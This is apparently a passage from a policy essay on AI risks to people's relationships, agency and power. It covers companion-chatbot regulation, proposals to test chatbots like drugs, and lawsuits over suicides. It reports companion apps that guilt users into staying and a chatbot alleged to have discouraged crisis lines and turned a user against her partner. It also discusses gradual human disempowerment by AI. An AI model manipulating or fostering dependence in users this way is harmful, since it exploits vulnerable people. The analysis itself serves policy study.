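The companionship trials lasted between two weeks and two months. The persuasion follow-up lasted about ten months but tested the effect of individual conversations rather than habitual use. No study lasting several years has compared people who confide in a chatbot, or let it make their decisions, with similar people who don't.

There is even less evidence about children. The Turkish trial involved teenagers, but it measured mathematics over a few sessions. The participants in the companionship trials were adults, some of them university students. Yet Kirk and colleagues cite reports that as many as 70 per cent of American teenagers, whose habits are still forming, have used AI for companionship.

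Better evidence will be hard to get. Few ethics committees would let researchers assign eleven-year-olds to confide in a chatbot for five years, and few parents could keep children in a comparison group away from chatbots for that long. Models also change faster than such a study could produce results. Fang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, and Kirk and colleagues found that the behaviour of new models became steadily more friendship-seeking between 2023 and 2025.

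Researchers could gather some of this evidence without a perfect experiment. If a school district introduced AI tutors in half its schools a year before the rest, they could compare the two groups of pupils, test them without the tutors, and ask both the pupils and their classmates how the pupils get on with other people. But the comparison would have to begin before the other schools adopted the tutors, and following the pupils into adulthood would take years, since an eleven-year-old in 2026 won't be 20 until 2035.

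## Institutions meant to protect persons and relationships

Legislators acted before that evidence was available. In November 2025, New York began to regulate AI companions, which are chatbots built for a continuing emotional relationship. California followed in January 2026 and China in July. They had to write new rules because safety regulators and competition authorities have few existing ones they can apply to AI companions.

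Safety regulators need an incident to act on, and the gradual loss of a relationship doesn't provide one. A man can lose the habit of phoning his sister over several hundred evenings, doing what he prefers on each of them. Courts have similar trouble with gradual harm. American families have sued OpenAI and Character.AI over chatbots that allegedly fostered dangerous emotional dependence and in extreme cases led to suicide, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*. In a suicide case, a court has a date, a victim and a transcript to examine, but it has none of these when a friendship never starts.

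Competition law might even make things worse. It protects customers from sellers who can give them less than they want, but companion apps compete by giving people more of what they want in the moment. A company that makes its companion less clingy may lose users to one that doesn't, and breaking up the largest company wouldn't remove that pressure.

### Testing chatbots as drugs are tested

The Pro-Human AI Declaration calls for developers to test chatbots for psychological harm before release, as companies test drugs. Vallor asked the Senate whether anyone would let Johnson & Johnson release a powerful heart drug in "beta" with no independent safety testing. A drug company usually tries a new drug on a few volunteers, then on patients to find a dose, and then in a large randomised trial against a placebo or an existing treatment. A regulator decides whether the results justify selling the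 drug, and doctors continue to report side effects after that.

Researchers could run such a trial for a chatbot, with word games or a waiting list instead of a placebo, but it would need to be very large to detect a rare harm. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 would develop suicidal thoughts in a given month anyway, and a chatbot doubles the rate to 2 in 1,000. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group. The month-long British trial of warm and cold chatbots, which was large for this field, had fewer than a tenth as many people in total.

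A small trial can also miss a harm that would affect many people once a product is widely used. If none of 1,000 users is harmed, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has over 300 million monthly users, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*. At that rate, about 900,000 of them could be harmed.

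A pill also stays the same after approval, while developers may change a chatbot every few weeks. A workable scheme would probably use quick tests with simulated users before each release, large trials for major versions, and compulsory reporting of harm after release. Tests with simulated users can show whether the chatbot recommends a helpline to someone in crisis, but not whether people become attached to it.

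China has a partly similar requirement. Providers must assess a companion service before launch, after significant technical changes, and when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The assessment covers how long people use the service, how the provider recognises users in extreme distress, and how it protects children and the elderly. But it is much less rigorous than a drug trial, because providers assess themselves and officials mostly review the paperwork.

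### Labels and duties of loyalty

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required companies to make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. The Future of Life Institute declaration goes further and says AI should not claim to be a professional or to have had experiences it lacks.

Labels prevent deception but do little about attachment, because people can love a chatbot while knowing what it is. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on his chatbot ELIZA for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it. Rzeczpospolita's *Koniec z miłością do chatbota?* quotes a 22-year-old in Shenzhen whose virtual girlfriend began to behave differently under the new Chinese rules. She already knows that her companion is a chatbot, but she trusts that it always loved her and is now just more limited by the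 law.

A duty of loyalty governs how the company uses the attachment. Doctors and lawyers must put their clients' interests before their own, keep confidences and disclose conflicts of interest, because clients reveal a great deal and usually can't check the advice. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued in 2016 that online companies holding personal data are in a similar position and should have similar duties. The declaration's version is narrower because it covers only AI that does the work of such professions, but it adds informed consent and the duty to report certain dangers to the authorities.

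The shopping assistant described earlier recommends purchases on evenings when its user sounds lonely. Every recommendation might be truthful, and the user might never become addicted. The company would still breach a duty of loyalty, because it used his loneliness to earn a commission.

The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that the directors of such companies already owe loyalty to shareholders, who profit when users stay longer. Doctors also earn money from their patients, but a disloyal doctor can lose her licence. Some legislators have therefore reserved certain work for licensed professionals. In 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy on its own. California's AB 1979 stops hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

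Loyalty is harder to define for an AI companion than for a lawyer. A companion loyal to a user's wishes would talk to her all night, even when loyalty to her interests would mean telling her to go to bed. Someone at the company that makes the companion would have to decide what her interests were.

### A right to a human decision

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, restricts how employers use automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If it relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The employee must receive a written notice with a human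 contact, and can request a description of her own data that the system used.

National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of software that examines time cards and flags a worker for chronic absence. A reviewer checks her file and finds that she was on protected leave, so the employer can't use the flag against her.

The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes a manager an hour and costs $50, an employer that considered only this penalty would expect to save money by skipping reviews if it thought fewer than one in ten violations would be caught. The possibility of punitive damages and legal fees makes skipping reviews less attractive.

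A harder problem is that the statute doesn't define "primarily relies", as National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) points out. An employer could avoid the review and the notice by claiming that its software was only one consideration among several, but it would have to prove that claim if the matter reached court.

The law is also narrower than the version Newsom vetoed in 2025, which covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). Elletson (2025) reports in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* that Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that applied even to innocuous tools. Europeans have had a broader right since 2018 under the EU's data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions with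 legal or similarly serious effects.

One reason to want a human reviewer, besides accuracy, is that a person can make exceptions. A worker can tell a manager that her mother was dying, and the manager can decide that the rule shouldn't apply this time. That matters to people who think dignity includes being judged by someone who could be in the same position. But the California law requires the reviewer only to check the evidence, so a manager could comply fully without feeling any sympathy for the worker.

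### What the EU, China and two American states forbid

| | Main rules | Who enforces them | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5, since February 2025 | No manipulative or deceptive techniques, and no exploiting age, disability or poverty, if this distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm | National authorities | Up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover |
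| China's interim measures, since July 2026 | No inducing dependence or addiction; no emotional manipulation into harmful decisions; no virtual partners or relatives for minors | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Fines up to about $30,000; suspension of the service |
| California SB 243, since January 2026 | Disclosure of AI where users could be misled; suicide protocol; for known minors, break reminders every three hours and safeguards against sexual images | Injured users, by suing | At least $1,000 in damages per violation |
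| New York's companion law, since November 2025 | Suicide protocol; reminders every three hours that the companion isn't human | State attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day |

These laws differ most in how they treat ordinary commercial tricks. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues found in 2025 that popular companion apps answered roughly four in ten goodbyes with a manipulative message, such as one that made the user feel guilty for leaving. In their experiments, these messages increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

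Chinese law requires providers to stop promptly when a user asks to leave and forbids them from obstructing the exit by continuing the conversation, whether or not this hurts anyone. In the EU, an official would have to show that significant harm was at least reasonably likely. A recital of the Act mentions harm that accumulates over time, but it would be hard to show that five extra minutes of conversation at a time add up to such harm. The New York and California laws don't address this practice. An early draft of California's bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards, which encourage compulsive use, but legislators removed the provision.

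Little is publicly known about how the European and American rules have affected users. Companies responded to the Chinese rules almost at once. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent stopped letting users create companions inside their general chatbots, and NetEase closed its separate companion app. Users had created more than eight million characters on ByteDance's Doubao, according to IBTimes UK's *'He Really Is Like My Family, Like My Lover'*. The fines are trivial for companies of this size, so the threat to suspend a service and the duty of app stores to refuse apps that had not been assessed probably mattered more.

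The ban on dependence may be only part of the reason for these withdrawals. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports that companies had already been tightening their services, mainly because of sexual content. Dedicated companion apps such as ByteDance's Maoxiang are still running, with stricter limits and age checks, and some users have moved from Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen to several other chatbots.

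*New regulations reshaping how people interact with AI companions* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, describes a 20-year-old student who finds that the new pop-ups help her keep track of time, and a 16-year-old who used Doubao partly for problems he didn't know who to talk to about. He stopped when the feature disappeared. The regulations worked as intended for him if he now talks to a friend, but they made him worse off if he talks to nobody. In a Chinese survey from late 2025 cited by Rzeczpospolita, only 9.6 per cent of young people had used professional help for emotional problems.

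The rules also hurt adults. One woman quoted by IBTimes UK had talked to the same AI companion for over two years. Users can save their chats but can't move the companion's personality to another service. Others have avoided the rules, including a 25-year-old doctoral student who uses a VPN to reach an American model.

The rules also identify vulnerable people mainly by age. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong and Wang (董 and 汪, 2026) consider this too crude and would take users' mental condition into account. A depressed 30-year-old may need more protection than a cheerful 70-year-old. But to find out who is depressed, a company would have to examine private conversations that most people would want it to leave alone.

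### Children

Chinese providers must not offer a virtual partner or relative to anyone under 18, and need a guardian's consent to offer other companion services to children under 14. Minors get a restricted mode with time limits. Parents can receive safety alerts, read summaries of their child's use and block particular characters.

Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in support of such rules. Over 20 per cent said they wanted to chat only with AI, not with real people. A survey taken at one time can't show whether chatbots make children less interested in talking to people or lonely children turn to chatbots.

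On the day he signed SB 243, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, because he feared its broad restrictions could amount to a ban on chatbots for minors. According to Global Times, the United Kingdom plans a minimum age of 18 for chatbots offering sexualised or romantic companionship.

Any age limit requires an age check, and a reliable check usually requires adults to identify themselves too. Even so, some Chinese minors have got around the checks. The parental summaries can also endanger children. For example, a girl who confides in a chatbot because her father beats her is in more danger if he can read what she discussed.

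### Families, schools, unions and churches

In Catholic social teaching, on which Pope Leo's encyclical draws, the principle of subsidiarity determines who should do this work. As Pius XI set it out in 1931, it means that a larger body should not take over what a smaller one can do well. The larger body must also help when the smaller one can't cope. A family would decide whether a ten-year-old may use a chatbot at bedtime, and a school would decide which essays pupils write by hand. The state would do what neither can, such as forcing a company to reveal how it trains its AI companions.

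Relying on families and small institutions to protect people and their relationships has considerable advantages. A mother sees that her son has stopped inviting friends home long before any official could. Small institutions can also try different rules, so a Catholic school and a secular one may disagree about AI companions without either imposing its view on the country.

SB 947 already has an element of subsidiarity. A union agreement can replace the statute for the workers it covers if it explicitly waives the law and contains its own protection from algorithmic management. This option is limited because only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union.

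Families have a related difficulty, because parents who forbid a chatbot that every other girl in the class uses may leave their daughter lonelier. American parents who wanted to delay smartphones tried to solve this problem with the Wait Until 8th pledge, which takes effect only when ten families in a child's year have signed. A similar pledge might work for chatbots in a close-knit school, but it is a lot to ask of parents who work nights and don't know nine other families. These parents also face companies that can test thousands of versions of a product on their children. Families and other small institutions sometimes harm their own members, so the state can't leave everything to them.

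### The neutrality objection

Liberals can object that the state has no legitimate role in protecting human nature. Their argument has three premises: citizens reasonably disagree about how to live, the state shouldn't choose among their views, and a law that protects "human nature" makes such a choice. If all three are true, the law is illegitimate even if it works.

People clearly disagree about this. The doctoral student with the VPN hopes that AI will replace men, and she finds peace in keeping away from them. A priest would think she was missing something essential to human life. Neither has the facts wrong, and no experiment would settle their disagreement.

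The claim that the state must stay neutral between ways of life is more doubtful. Most states pay for museums and national parks, which favours some ways of life over others. Raz rejected neutrality and thought governments should promote worthwhile lives. But he also thought coercing people usually damages their autonomy, so governments should mostly use gentler means than prohibition. On his view, subsidising youth clubs would be easier to justify than banning AI girlfriends for adults.

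The claim that such laws choose a way of life is true of some of them. In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, Xin Yanyan (辛, 2026) compares a draft of the Chinese rules with the New York and California laws. In her account, American legislators treat AI as a neutral tool, let users decide what sort of relationship they want, and step in only for extreme dangers such as suicide, while the Chinese rules start from users' vulnerability and build social values into the product's design. She means this partly as praise of the Chinese approach, but a liberal could cite the same comparison against it.

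The best reply to the objection comes from Vallor's account of self-governance. A state that protects people's ability to judge for themselves doesn't take sides between the priest and the student, because both need that ability to hold and defend their views. The liberal philosopher John Rawls likewise allowed the state to require schools to prepare children for citizenship. But the reply justifies protecting judgement much better than it justifies protecting friendship, since people without friends can still vote sensibly.

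### The free-speech objection

A chatbot's output is mostly words, so limits on what it may express can be limits on speech. Even if a program has no rights, its developer may have a right to publish and its users a right to listen. The free-speech objection is strongest against vague rules about content. For example, a ban on "emotional manipulation" could cover a love letter, a sermon or a charity appeal if officials read it broadly.

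Chinese law illustrates the danger. The ban on inducing dependence is in the same article as bans on content that incites subversion or violates "socialist core values", and the same agencies enforce all of them. Latham & Watkins expects providers to comply by checking training data and filtering output. A filter that stops a companion chatbot from begging a user to stay can also stop it from discussing a banned protest.

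American courts haven't settled how far the First Amendment protects chatbots. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a 14-year-old's suicide, to hold that Character.AI's output was protected speech, and the parties later settled. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the psychological studies showed correlation at best. Much of the evidence on heavy chatbot use is also correlational. But in 2025 the Supreme Court let Texas require age checks on pornographic sites.

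Rules that require a short factual label are therefore fairly safe in American courts. Rules about design, such as one requiring a working exit button, are probably defensible. A rule against "excessively catering" to adults, like China's, would be very hard to defend.

### Rules that need no theory of human nature

Legislators could try to avoid both objections by regulating only children's products, deception and compulsive design. Nearly everyone accepts that an eleven-year-old can't consent the way an adult can. People who have been deceived haven't agreed to what they got. A compulsive product makes people act against their own wishes, so regulators can restrict it without deciding how people ought to live.

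The last claim is testable. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave about 2,000 American adults various incentives and tools to limit their phone use. They estimated that self-control problems caused 31 per cent of social media use. A regulator could use a similar method on AI companions, with users' own preferences as the standard. It could ask people how long they want to spend, let them set limits, and compare the results.

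The strategy relies on more theory than it appears to when it is applied to children, because a regulator needs some idea of healthy growth to decide whether a chatbot stunts a child's growth. The philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea that children have a right to an open future is modest, because it requires only that they reach adulthood able to choose among many kinds of life. Some religious parents reject even that, because they want their children to live one particular kind of life.

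These rules also leave contented adults unprotected. If a man delegates every decision to an honest assistant, nobody has deceived or trapped him, so the rules give the state no ground to intervene. Anyone who thinks the man's life has gone badly wrong would have to persuade him.

A man who stays at home with his AI assistant slightly affects other people. His neighbour has one fewer person to play chess with, and may have nobody if most of the street does the same. A liberal could treat this as a harm to others, like pollution, and so justify paying for a chess club without deciding whether chess is better than a chatbot, but it is less clear that a liberal could justify making anyone attend.

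## Cases that fall into more than one category

California's law on companion chatbots requires a suicide protocol for all users, to prevent deaths, and break reminders for children, to limit attachment. It makes sense to have both in one statute because the same conversations can lead to both harms.

The three categories of danger can't be mutually exclusive, because they describe different kinds of thing. Death is an outcome, unaccountable power is a relation between those who hold it and the people under them, and distortion is a condition of a person. If an AI system contributed to a death, it may also be true that nobody had to answer for the system, or that its users had become worse at looking after themselves or each other.

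| Case | Could people die or be injured? | Is someone's power unaccountable? | Do capacities or relationships get worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital | Yes | No | No |
| A man lets an honest assistant make all his decisions | No | No | Yes, on Vallor's account |
| A company secretly trains its model to praise one party | No | Yes | Perhaps, since voters judge less independently |
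| A president uses loyal drones to stay in office | Probably | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Doctors get worse at finding polyps without AI | Yes, if they miss cancers | No | They lose a skill, but hardly a central human capacity |
| A user dies by suicide after months of talking to a chatbot | Yes | In part | Yes, if the chatbot displaced other people |
| AI takes over most paid work | Indirectly | Probably | Disputed |
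| Economy, culture and state gradually stop needing people | Possibly, at the end | Yes | Probably |
| One generation designs the minds of all later ones | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |

A case can get more than one "yes" because one event fits two categories (overlap) or because one harm causes another (causation). If a dictator has a critic shot, the two categories overlap, since the shooting is both a death and a use of unaccountable power. China's Great Leap Forward is an example of causation. Officials were afraid to report poor harvests to their superiors, and tens of millions of people starved. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that no substantial famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press. Food aid could have saved lives in China without changing the government, but no similar measure could separate the two harms in the shooting, because they are the same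 event.

### Suicides after long use of a chatbot

Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer from Montreal, died by suicide in July 2025. Her mother sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a San Francisco court on 11 June 2026. Hamit (2026) reports in *OpenAI sued by Canadian mother alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter’s suicide* that Carrier started using ChatGPT for technical problems in 2023 and began discussing suicidal thoughts with it the next year. Her mother alleges that the chatbot at first directed Carrier to emergency services but, after updates that made it sound more human, acted as her confidant, best friend and therapist, criticised her partner and discouraged her from using crisis lines.

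IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* adds that Carrier had a diagnosis of borderline personality disorder and, by her mother's count, expressed suicidal thoughts to the chatbot about 41 times. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said the conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. It also said it trains its models to direct people at risk to real-world help. The mother's claims are allegations, not court findings.

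If the allegations are true, the case involves both a death and the failure of a relationship. A chatbot that turned Carrier against her partner would have harmed her even if she had lived. OpenAI's power is partly accountable. The company decided how its chatbot would talk to someone in her condition, and no outside body had to approve that decision. Other families allege that it compressed months of planned safety tests of GPT-4o into a week so that it could launch before Google. But a court can make the company explain itself and pay damages, and Hamit reports that OpenAI faces 18 similar suits in California. This accountability comes mainly after the fact and for harms serious enough to sue over, so a user who merely drifted away from her friends would probably have no case.

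The mother's argument also depends on her claim that the chatbot's behaviour contributed to the death. Carrier's illness may instead have led her both to confide in a chatbot and to end her life. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people, some of whom would die whatever a chatbot told them. A court therefore has to examine the particular conversations.

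The death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy, less clearly involved a relationship. According to his parents, whose account appears in LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), he used ChatGPT only occasionally for nearly three years, for homework, cameras and hiking routes, and then began asking it about Stoicism in January 2026. They allege that over the next three months it led him towards nihilism and reinforced troubling ideas about death. They also allege that nobody alerted them when he asked it about ending his life, 23 days before he died. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, announced their suit together with two others against OpenAI.

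His parents complain mainly about what the chatbot told a child and its failure to warn an adult. In this account, they don't claim that he gave up his friends for the chatbot. A rule against emotional dependence might have done little for him, but an alert to his parents might have helped. The two deaths therefore suggest different safeguards, even though the outcomes look alike.

### Mass job loss

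If AI takes over most paid work in a country within fifteen years, people will lose their wages, and unless something replaces the money, some will die early. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter (2009) studied experienced male workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in the 1980s. In the year after the layoffs, the men's death rate was 50 to 100 per cent higher than expected. If the lasting part of the effect continued, a man who lost his job at 40 would die a year to a year and a half earlier. These men lived in a declining industrial region, so the figures may not apply to a country that shared the gains from AI. California's definition of catastrophic risk wouldn't cover such deaths, because they don't come from a single incident.

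People also lose bargaining power. A worker who can resign has some hold over her employer, and workers who strike together can stop a city. A government can replace their wages, but the payments don't restore this power. If officials or a few companies can stop the payments whenever they like, the people who live on them are in much the same position as Pettit's slave with the easygoing master. This outcome isn't inevitable. Pensioners live partly on public money, which few politicians dare to cut because pensioners vote.

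The third loss is recognition. In *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992), Fukuyama draws on Plato and Hegel to argue that people want others to acknowledge their worth, as well as wanting goods. In *Identity* (2018), he adds that people often experience economic distress as a loss of identity rather than a lack of resources. Someone with a job usually knows that somebody needs her work, but she doesn't learn that from a payment everyone receives.

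There is good evidence that recognition matters. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in 2014 that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although they still had no job. Once retired, they no longer fell short of what others expected of them. But this also gives a reason to doubt that job loss distorts human nature, because if the pain comes from an expectation that adults should work, it may fade once hardly any adults do.

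An older study suggests that the harm of unemployment may not fade quickly. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel visited Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory had closed and left most families without work. The villagers had far more free time, and most of their neighbors were also unemployed, yet they borrowed about half as many library books as two years earlier. They were also very poor, so the study can't separate the effects of losing work from those of losing money. Nobody has observed a large society in which most people are comfortable and unemployed, so we don't know whether people there would lack recognition.

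### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and five colleagues argued in 2025 that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system rebelling or seeking power. They call this gradual disempowerment. They published one version, *Position*, at a leading machine-learning conference as a position paper, a format for arguments rather than experimental results.

They start from two reasons why institutions serve people. People steer institutions deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and institutions can't neglect people too badly because they need them to keep running. As AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people, institutions need them less, and deliberate steering also gets harder.

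Companies now pay people to work, and people spend their wages on things they want, so companies make those things. If AI does the work, people earn less in wages, and companies have less reason to produce for them. A power company might sell most of its electricity to data centres and buy most of its equipment from other automated companies. Managers would also lose influence over decisions, because a company that waits two days for human approval may lose the contract to one that doesn't.

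Ideas have so far needed people to spread them. That gives people some protection, since a belief that ruins everyone who holds it tends to die out. If AI systems write most of the songs and news and also keep people company, an idea can spread widely just by holding its human audience's attention, even if it does them no good.

States would also need citizens less if AI companies paid most of the taxes, as Hadshar argued, and AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials. Politicians might still pass the laws, but they could come to rely on AI for advice on what to pass, how to write it and even what the existing law is.

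Each change makes the others easier. Companies that earn most of the money can pay for lobbying and for much of the culture. A state that depends on their taxes has a reason to protect them. Voters who spend their days with AI companions may think it sensible to hand over more work to AI. The obvious remedy, a tax on AI that funds an income for everyone, makes people depend more on the state's willingness to pay. If the payments stopped, people who could no longer earn a living might go hungry, like a pensioner who loses her pension.

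Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse. He thinks that Kulveit and colleagues leave out conflict and organised resistance, and he borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of a technology to an open door, which people must still decide to walk through. The objection has some support, since California has already restricted automated dismissals and China has restricted AI companions. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that strikes, votes and taxes would lose their force, so early resistance proves little about resistance twenty years later. Jedlička's own alternative is not very reassuring either, because he expects that the mere anticipation of advanced AI could cause major social conflict.

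*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a different criticism, guessing that gradual disempowerment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what people want. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, since people are often selfish and incompetent and a well-aligned system might do better. That is a reasonable point about outcomes, but a wise guardian whom nobody can dismiss is still a master in Pettit's sense. The case for handing over decisions is much stronger if people can take them back.

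Some alignment researchers reply that future aligned systems will solve the problem. *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a follow-up defending the paper, treats this reply as a way of avoiding the argument. It may be, but explaining why people find the reply attractive doesn't show that it's wrong.

Much of the disagreement is about whether owning AI would keep people in charge. Those who think it would point out that shareholders can let AI run a company and still collect the profits. They add that ambitious people won't knowingly vote away their own power, and could ask AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose it. Those who doubt it reply with the example of two rival teams. One asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible, and the other asks for the same on condition that its human members stay in charge. The team without the condition will probably win,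 and its members may no longer control it.

Defenders also mention the British tax authority, which collects money in the name of a king who has no real say over how the government spends it. The history behind that example is less helpful to them, because English kings lost their power through open conflict, in which Parliament's side beheaded one king and drove out another, rather than through a quiet drift.

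The claim that people's usefulness protects them seems sound, but it is much less certain that little else would. Owners, voters and courts would all have to fail to protect people for years, while many of them could see what was happening.

Gradual disempowerment is clearly a case of unaccountable power, though an unusual one, because perhaps no person holds the power. A parliament could summon the minister who signed a decision and find that he can neither explain it nor change it. Gradual disempowerment is also likely to harm human safety and distort human nature, but it doesn't have to do either. Sienicki and Sienicki think people could be permanently disempowered "despite continued biological survival and material prosperity", and such people might still be clever and have good friends. Sienicki and Sienicki add that delegation alone doesn't amount to disempowerment, since people may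 keep a realistic way to reverse it.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one pathway that would lead to deaths indirectly. AI displaces workers, they lose autonomy, and finally they can't afford what they need to survive. Much of the protection would then have to come late in the sequence, by making sure people's basic needs are met.

### C. S. Lewis on power over human nature

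C. S. Lewis, an Oxford literary scholar and Christian writer, argued in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) that what people call humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others. Anyone who can pay may fly in an aeroplane, but its owners can refuse to carry him, and other people can use aeroplanes to bomb him. Lewis extended the argument to people not yet born. If one generation learned to shape its descendants' minds as it pleased, all later generations would be subject to its power, however impressive the machines they inherited. A few hundred people within that generation, whom Lewis called the Conditioners, would do the shaping.

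Parents and teachers have always shaped children, so Lewis had to explain why the Conditioners would be different. He answered that earlier teachers were themselves bound by the morality they taught. He called this morality the *Tao* and believed that the great traditions share its main principles. The Conditioners choose which morality to install, so they aren't bound by any. They can't justify their choice by duty or by the good of posterity, because they are also choosing whether people should care about these things. That leaves only their impulses, which come from heredity, digestion and the weather, so nature ends up ruling humanity through them.

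Unaccountable power and distortion of human nature overlap almost completely in the case of the Conditioners. When they give a girl her values, they exercise power over her and change what she is in the same act. She can't hold them to account if they are dead, and if they are alive, she will judge them by standards they chose for her.

Lewis's remedy differs from accountability, though. A teacher who sincerely follows the *Tao* would satisfy him, even if no parent, inspector or court could question that teacher. On Bovens's definition, the teacher would still be unaccountable.

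Jordan (2008), in *The Invention of Man*, defends the modification of minds against Lewis. He argues that people would choose changes based on their existing motives and what they know about themselves and the world, so they wouldn't be left with momentary impulses. Someone who values benevolence could make herself more benevolent and so, by Lewis's own standard, more human. This is a decent answer when people change their own minds, but it doesn't address changes imposed by others. Jordan deliberately does not critique Lewis's point about power at length, and offers only the hope that people who understand their desire to dominate will feel it less.

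AI companies have far less power than the Conditioners. A company can decide how its chatbot answers a child's questions about right and wrong, but the child also hears from parents, friends and teachers. Lewis's argument would apply more directly if one company or government supplied nearly everything children heard.

### How one harm leads to another

Lost skill is probably the most important causal link for AI, because so many safeguards rely on a person to notice mistakes. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little training in flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Investigators also found problems with the crew's coordination and the cockpit's warnings, so lack of practice was only one cause.

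Engineers who supervise AI could be in a similar position. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, programmers who had used an AI assistant were furthest behind the others on questions about finding errors in code. Engineers who can't find a fault may fail to prevent an accident and can't explain the fault to a regulator, so this loss of skill weakens both safety and accountability.

Harm can also spread in other directions:

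- **From power to relationships.** Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch found in 2021 that people in parts of East Germany where the secret police had more informers trusted each other less, even years after reunification.
- **From deaths to power.** After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised wiretaps without warrants. Most members of Congress learned about them from a newspaper in 2005.
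- **From danger to relationships.** If a terrorist used AI to start a pandemic, parents might keep their children at home during the years when they would normally learn to make friends.

AI played no part in the German or American examples, but neither depends on a particular technology. An AI system could do the work of many informers, and a government frightened by an AI-assisted attack could again act in secret. It is much harder to estimate how often any of these links would operate.

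### Whether the division still helps

If most serious cases involve several kinds of harm, the three categories are a poor way to sort them. They can also mislead people who try to add up risks. In the Delphi study, an expert thinking of gradual disempowerment could have assigned points to the same future under both power centralization and loss of human agency, so adding the two probabilities could count that future twice.

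The division is more useful for checking which problems a remedy leaves unsolved. If OpenAI improved ChatGPT so much that every suicidal user reached a trained person in time, it would prevent many deaths, but it would still decide largely on its own how attached the other users become. A generous basic income would prevent deaths from poverty but would not give people back the power to strike. Asking Lewis's two questions separately shows that Jordan has answered only one.

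This check works least well for gradual disempowerment. A labour ministry, an electoral commission and a school system could each do its job properly while assuming that the others were preserving human influence. Someone would also have to watch the three systems together. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure human influence across all of them, and a fairly simple first measure is the share of national income that goes to human workers.

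## When protection against one risk increases another

An official who watched the labour market, elections and schools for signs that people were losing influence would learn a great deal about a country, and a bad government could use that knowledge to control it. Many safeguards have side effects of this kind. The most serious conflict is between safety and accountable power, and it comes from four premises:

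1. Some AI capabilities could kill many people if anyone could use them.
2. To prevent this, governments have to restrict who has those capabilities.
3. Restriction leaves them with a few holders.
4. Those few are hard to hold to account.

If all four are true, protecting people's lives in this way makes power over them less accountable.

Bengio (2023), who supports strict regulation, concedes in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* that licensing and limits on the open release of very powerful systems could harm democracy by concentrating power. If only a few labs may work on the most dangerous systems, he writes, the people who control those labs "may wield dangerously excessive power". His admission carries some weight because he gains nothing by pointing out the drawbacks of a policy he favors.

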